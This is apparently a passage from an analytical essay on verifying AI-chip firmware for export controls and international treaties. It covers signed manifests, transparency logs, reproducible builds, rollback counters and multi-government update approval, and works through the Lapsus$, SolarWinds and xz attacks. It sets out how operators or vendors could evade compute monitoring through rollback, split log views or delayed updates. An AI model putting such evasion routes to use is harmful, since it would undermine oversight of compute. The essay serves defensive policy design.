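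NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* flatly denies that its chips have backdoors. It argues that hackers could exploit a backdoor, citing the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it gives a sceptical customer no way to check whether one exists. The post recommends "independent validation" but cites none for the H20.

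The People's Daily, a newspaper close to the Chinese Communist Party, still called for "convincing security evidence" after the denial, according to All About Industries. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been their only motive, since China also wants to promote its own chipmakers.

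NVIDIA's signed manifests couldn't have resolved the dispute, because they show only what NVIDIA approved, and China wanted to know whether NVIDIA had approved something harmful. A public log would have shown whether Chinese customers received the same firmware versions as everyone else. If NVIDIA had published source code that others could rebuild into the same firmware, Chinese engineers could have searched it for a remote shut-off, but they couldn't have checked the silicon this way. NVIDIA could also have offered a confidential review, as Huawei did in the United Kingdom.

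### A stolen key or a tampered build machine

Someone who steals the signing key can sign altered firmware without the vendor's cooperation. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), an analysis of security chips in cars, warns that a compromised key could let attackers deploy malicious but validly signed firmware on a large scale. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, writes that an attacker could get the same result by persuading a chipmaker employee to create a modified version.

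In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and other attackers soon used them to sign malware. These certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware, but the theft shows that an expiry date protects only people whose software enforces it.

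A log would let the maker spot the thief's entry, but the entry proves only that somebody used the key. Birkholz and colleagues say nobody can "frame" an issuer for a statement as long as the issuer keeps control of its keys. A vendor caught approving a backdoor could therefore claim its key had been stolen, and outsiders might have no way to tell whether that was true.

The SolarWinds attackers put a program on the build server that waited until a build began, swapped in an altered source file, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers, so the attackers didn't need to steal a signing key. The altered updates went out from March 2020, and nobody publicly identified them until December, when the security firm FireEye found them while investigating a break-in to its own network.

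A log would have recorded the altered SolarWinds updates as ordinary releases, because the company believed they were. Rebuilding the same source code on a clean machine would have produced a different binary. The source was private, so outsiders couldn't have made that comparison, but SolarWinds could have done it or paid someone it trusted to do so. This check fails if attackers corrupt a compiler that every rebuilder uses.

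### Harmful code in the published source

Rebuilders can't help if the published source already contains the harmful code. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. They had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a co-maintainer. Most of the harmful code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository.

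Because of where the script was, anyone who built from the packaged release would have got a matching binary with the backdoor in it, while building from the repository would have produced a clean binary that didn't match. Rebuilders should therefore start from the repository, where reviewers are most likely to look, and treat any difference between it and the release package as a warning.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor 34 days after the first affected release. He found it by chance, after noticing that logins on his test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. A chip vendor could hide harmful code in its source more easily than Jia Tan did, because it writes most of the firmware itself and doesn't have to win the trust of other maintainers.

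### A false verdict or a captured log

These checks do not protect a customer who relies on a verification service that ignores them. A service under pressure could report a pass for a chip running firmware 70. The log and the rebuilders would still have the correct information, but the customer would never consult it.

Customers can avoid this by running the verifier themselves. If they use a service, they should at least keep the GPU's signed report. It contains the measurements and the chip's signature, so another verifier can check it later and expose a false pass. Similarly, a regulator that received only NVIDIA's verdicts under Fleet Intelligence would have nothing to recheck.

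If one government controls the log and enough of its witnesses, it can show 70 to the target and hide it from everyone else. Attaching receipts from several logs doesn't necessarily help, because SCITT doesn't require a verifier to check more than one. A verifier that checks only one is only as safe as the weakest log it accepts, unless every log has to meet the same requirement for independent witnesses.

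### Rollback to a flawed version

Rollback to old firmware gets past all four arrangements because the maker approved that firmware. Its signature and log entry are genuine, and rebuilders may have confirmed it years ago. An operator who wants to evade monitoring can load it and exploit a flaw that has since become public.

The usual defence is a counter in the chip that can only go up and sets the lowest version the chip will run. Suppose the counter is at 5, and version 7 fixes a serious flaw in version 6. A chip running version 7 can still go back to version 6 until somebody raises the counter to 7. Petrie therefore wants chips to include the counter's value in their attestations.

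NVIDIA's H100 has rollback protection, according to a product brief that Petrie quotes. The brief describes a security device that checks the firmware stored on the board before letting the GPU start. The driver loads more firmware later, and that firmware would also need a minimum version to prevent rollback. NVIDIA's verifier reports the versions a GPU is running, but none of the 31 fields it returns gives the lowest version the GPU would accept.

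Someone also has to raise the counter. *FAARM* (2025), a security design for Arm's Mali GPUs, raises it automatically. Before loading an update, trusted code on the main processor checks a signature covering the firmware's hash and manifest, and requires a higher version number than the last one it accepted. It then loads the firmware, locks the memory holding it and records the new version number.

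On OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, by contrast, the device owner's software can ask to change the minimum, according to MacDonald and colleagues. This suits a company protecting its own servers, but under a treaty the owner is the party being inspected and may prefer to keep the minimum low.

Automatic rollback protection can also help an attacker. If the newest version turns out to contain a backdoor, the chip cannot go back to the last good version, and customers have to wait for the maker to release another. It would be safer to set separate minimum versions in the verifier and the chip. The verifier can require the new version immediately, because its rule can be relaxed if the version proves bad. The chip's counter, which nobody can lower, should rise only after outsiders have had time to examine the release.

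A verifier's minimum firmware version is enforced only when someone checks, so an operator could load an older version between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that the right firmware stays loaded. For example, the chip could have a secure counter that records every firmware change, or the verifier could send queries at random times and require a quick answer.

Operators can also choose not to update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a state that quietly delays an update until its rivals have installed it, and is then the only one still able to break the new rules. Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by making chips stop working unless they regularly receive a licence that specifies a minimum version. If licences lasted three months, an operator could ignore an update for up to that long.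 Shorter licences would reduce the delay but burden operators more. The licences don't need an internet connection, so this could work in an isolated data centre.

### Approval by several governments

A verifier can refuse to trust a chip, but it can't stop the chip from running altered firmware. Some treaty proposals would have the chip itself block any update that lacks approval from several parties.

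In Petrie and Aarne's basic procedure, the guarantee processor hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures that came with it. It ignores any from parties not on its list, counts each party only once, and accepts the update when it has k valid signatures from the n listed parties. Neither a thief with the maker's key nor a single government could then get an update accepted alone. The procedure doesn't check version numbers, so an old update with enough signatures would pass again. Petrie and Aarne therefore require rollback protection as a separate feature.

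They suggest setting k higher for a whole-system update than for a small change to one setting. An update that changes the list of signers or the value of k should need the most signatures, because otherwise a temporary majority could take permanent control.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, a state couldn't stop the others from agreeing on an update that slowed down the chips it relied on. Their basic design therefore makes a small group of major states or blocs the approvers and requires all of them to sign. As a result, the rules can only be as strict as the approver most willing to accept risk will allow. Adding approvers makes agreement even slower.

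Each update in this design would expire, for example after three months, and a chip with expired firmware would lock down or switch to a restricted mode. One state could then disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the current version's expiry date. With only three approvers, though, any two could still refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third.

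Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. If it took only a few approvers to extend a version, they could publicly sign a stricter update and secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the device couldn't produce two conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research. A public log could also help if chips accepted an extension only with a receipt from a log whose witnesses were in several countries.

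Multi-party approval is still far from being used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a related idea, in which several governments would have to approve a chip's operating licence, and finds no prototype. It lists unanswered questions about how to manage the keys, how to choose the governments, and what to do if one doesn't respond. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about verification overall, partly because physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors on site could watch an operator install an update.

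### An illustrative acceptance rule

The protections discussed so far work best together. The following rule is an original illustration, not a published proposal, and its numbers are only examples. A verifier accepts a firmware value if it meets all five conditions:

1. The maker has signed a manifest that lists the value.
2. The manifest has a log receipt with countersignatures from at least k = 5 of n = 7 witnesses, and no country hosts more than two of the seven.
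3. At least q = 3 of m = 5 rebuilders report that the public source gives this value, and no country hosts more than two of the five.
4. At least 14 days have passed since the witnesses countersigned the entry.
5. The version is no lower than the verifier's current minimum.

Suppose a government secretly orders the maker to approve the value 70 for one customer. The maker signs it, which is enough today. To meet the second condition, the maker also has to put 70 in a public log. The third condition then fails, because building the public source still gives 67. The maker could then only publish the altered source, let the rebuilders confirm 70, and hope that for 14 days nobody finds the code that copies customers' data.

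| Condition | What an attacker needs to defeat it | Who could block an update |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's signature | The maker's key or cooperation | The maker |
| Log receipt from 5 of 7 witnesses | Three dishonest witnesses, to hide the entry | Three witnesses, or the log's operator |
| Matches from 3 of 5 rebuilders | Three dishonest rebuilders, or harmful code in the source | Three rebuilders |
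| 14-day wait | A change that nobody finds in time | Nobody, but every update is late |
| Minimum version | A flaw in a version that is still allowed | Whoever sets the minimum, by setting it too high |

Under the collusion bound, a split view requires 2k − n = 3 dishonest witnesses. Blocking an update requires n − k + 1 = 3 witnesses. A country with two witnesses therefore cannot do either alone, although it could block a release while a third witness was offline. To stop the log's operator from blocking updates, verifiers could accept a second log in another country under the same witness rule.

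If q of m rebuilders must report a match, it takes q dishonest rebuilders to produce a false match and m − q + 1 to block an update. These two numbers always add up to m + 1, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. Suppose there are five rebuilders and one country can have two of them. Requiring four matches would mean a false match took four dishonest rebuilders, but the country's two could block every update. Requiring three is the only rule that stops two rebuilders from doing either.

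Using several rebuilders also reduces the risk from ordinary break-ins. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each rebuilder, and the chances are independent, the chance of compromising at least three of the five is about 0.9%. If the rebuilders share a compiler or a cloud provider, the chances aren't independent, and the real risk could be much closer to 10%.

The benefit of the waiting period is harder to estimate. If outsiders found harmful changes at a steady rate, with half found within 30 days, a 14-day wait would stop about 28% of them and a 90-day wait about 88%. The xz backdoor would have passed a 14-day wait, because Freund found it only after 34 days, and the SolarWinds updates went unidentified for about nine months. Freund found the backdoor only because he was running the new version, so a wait works better if some people install each release early on test machines.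 AI reviewers like those MacDonald and colleagues tested are cheap enough to scan every release during the wait.

Public rebuilds could not meet the third condition for closed firmware. A verifier could instead require matching attestable builds and approval from several confidential reviewers. The maker would then not have to publish altered source, so the rule would work only if those reviewers spotted the change.

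### Urgent patches and vetoes

The 14-day wait is hardest to defend when a release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, because customers would keep running vulnerable firmware during it. But if verifiers exempted any release labeled urgent, a vendor under a secret order would label its altered release urgent.

A compromise would be an emergency route with a one-day wait and stricter conditions elsewhere, such as matches from all five rebuilders. Any single rebuilder could then block the emergency route, but only delay the update by at most 13 days, because it could still go through the normal route. The verifier could mark chips running an emergency version as provisional, and customers could keep their most sensitive work off them until the full 14 days had passed. The chip's own counter shouldn't rise during that time, so that the chip can return to its earlier firmware if the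 update turns out to be malicious.

This compromise doesn't catch harmful code in the source, because all five rebuilders would reproduce it. One day is very little time to find such code, but an independent reviewer could concentrate on the lines that changed, which should be few enough to manage in a genuine urgent fix. If a supposed emergency release changed thousands of lines, that would be a reason to send it through the normal route.

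The limit of two witnesses and two rebuilders per country also works only if countries act separately. China might reasonably treat the United States and its close allies as one bloc. If only two blocs take part, one has at least four of the seven witnesses, which is enough to hide an entry or block an update. That bloc or the other has at least three of the five rebuilders, which is enough to fake a match or block an update. The limit prevents this only if countries that both sides consider neutral fill the remaining places.

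Without such countries, each side could require a countersignature from its own witness and a match from its own rebuilder. Each would then have a veto, as in Aarne and Petrie's design. But if the verifiers enforce this rule and the chips don't, a side that refuses an update can only refuse to trust chips that run it. The other side can still install the update to fix flaws in its firmware, but its chips will fail inspection until the two sides agree.
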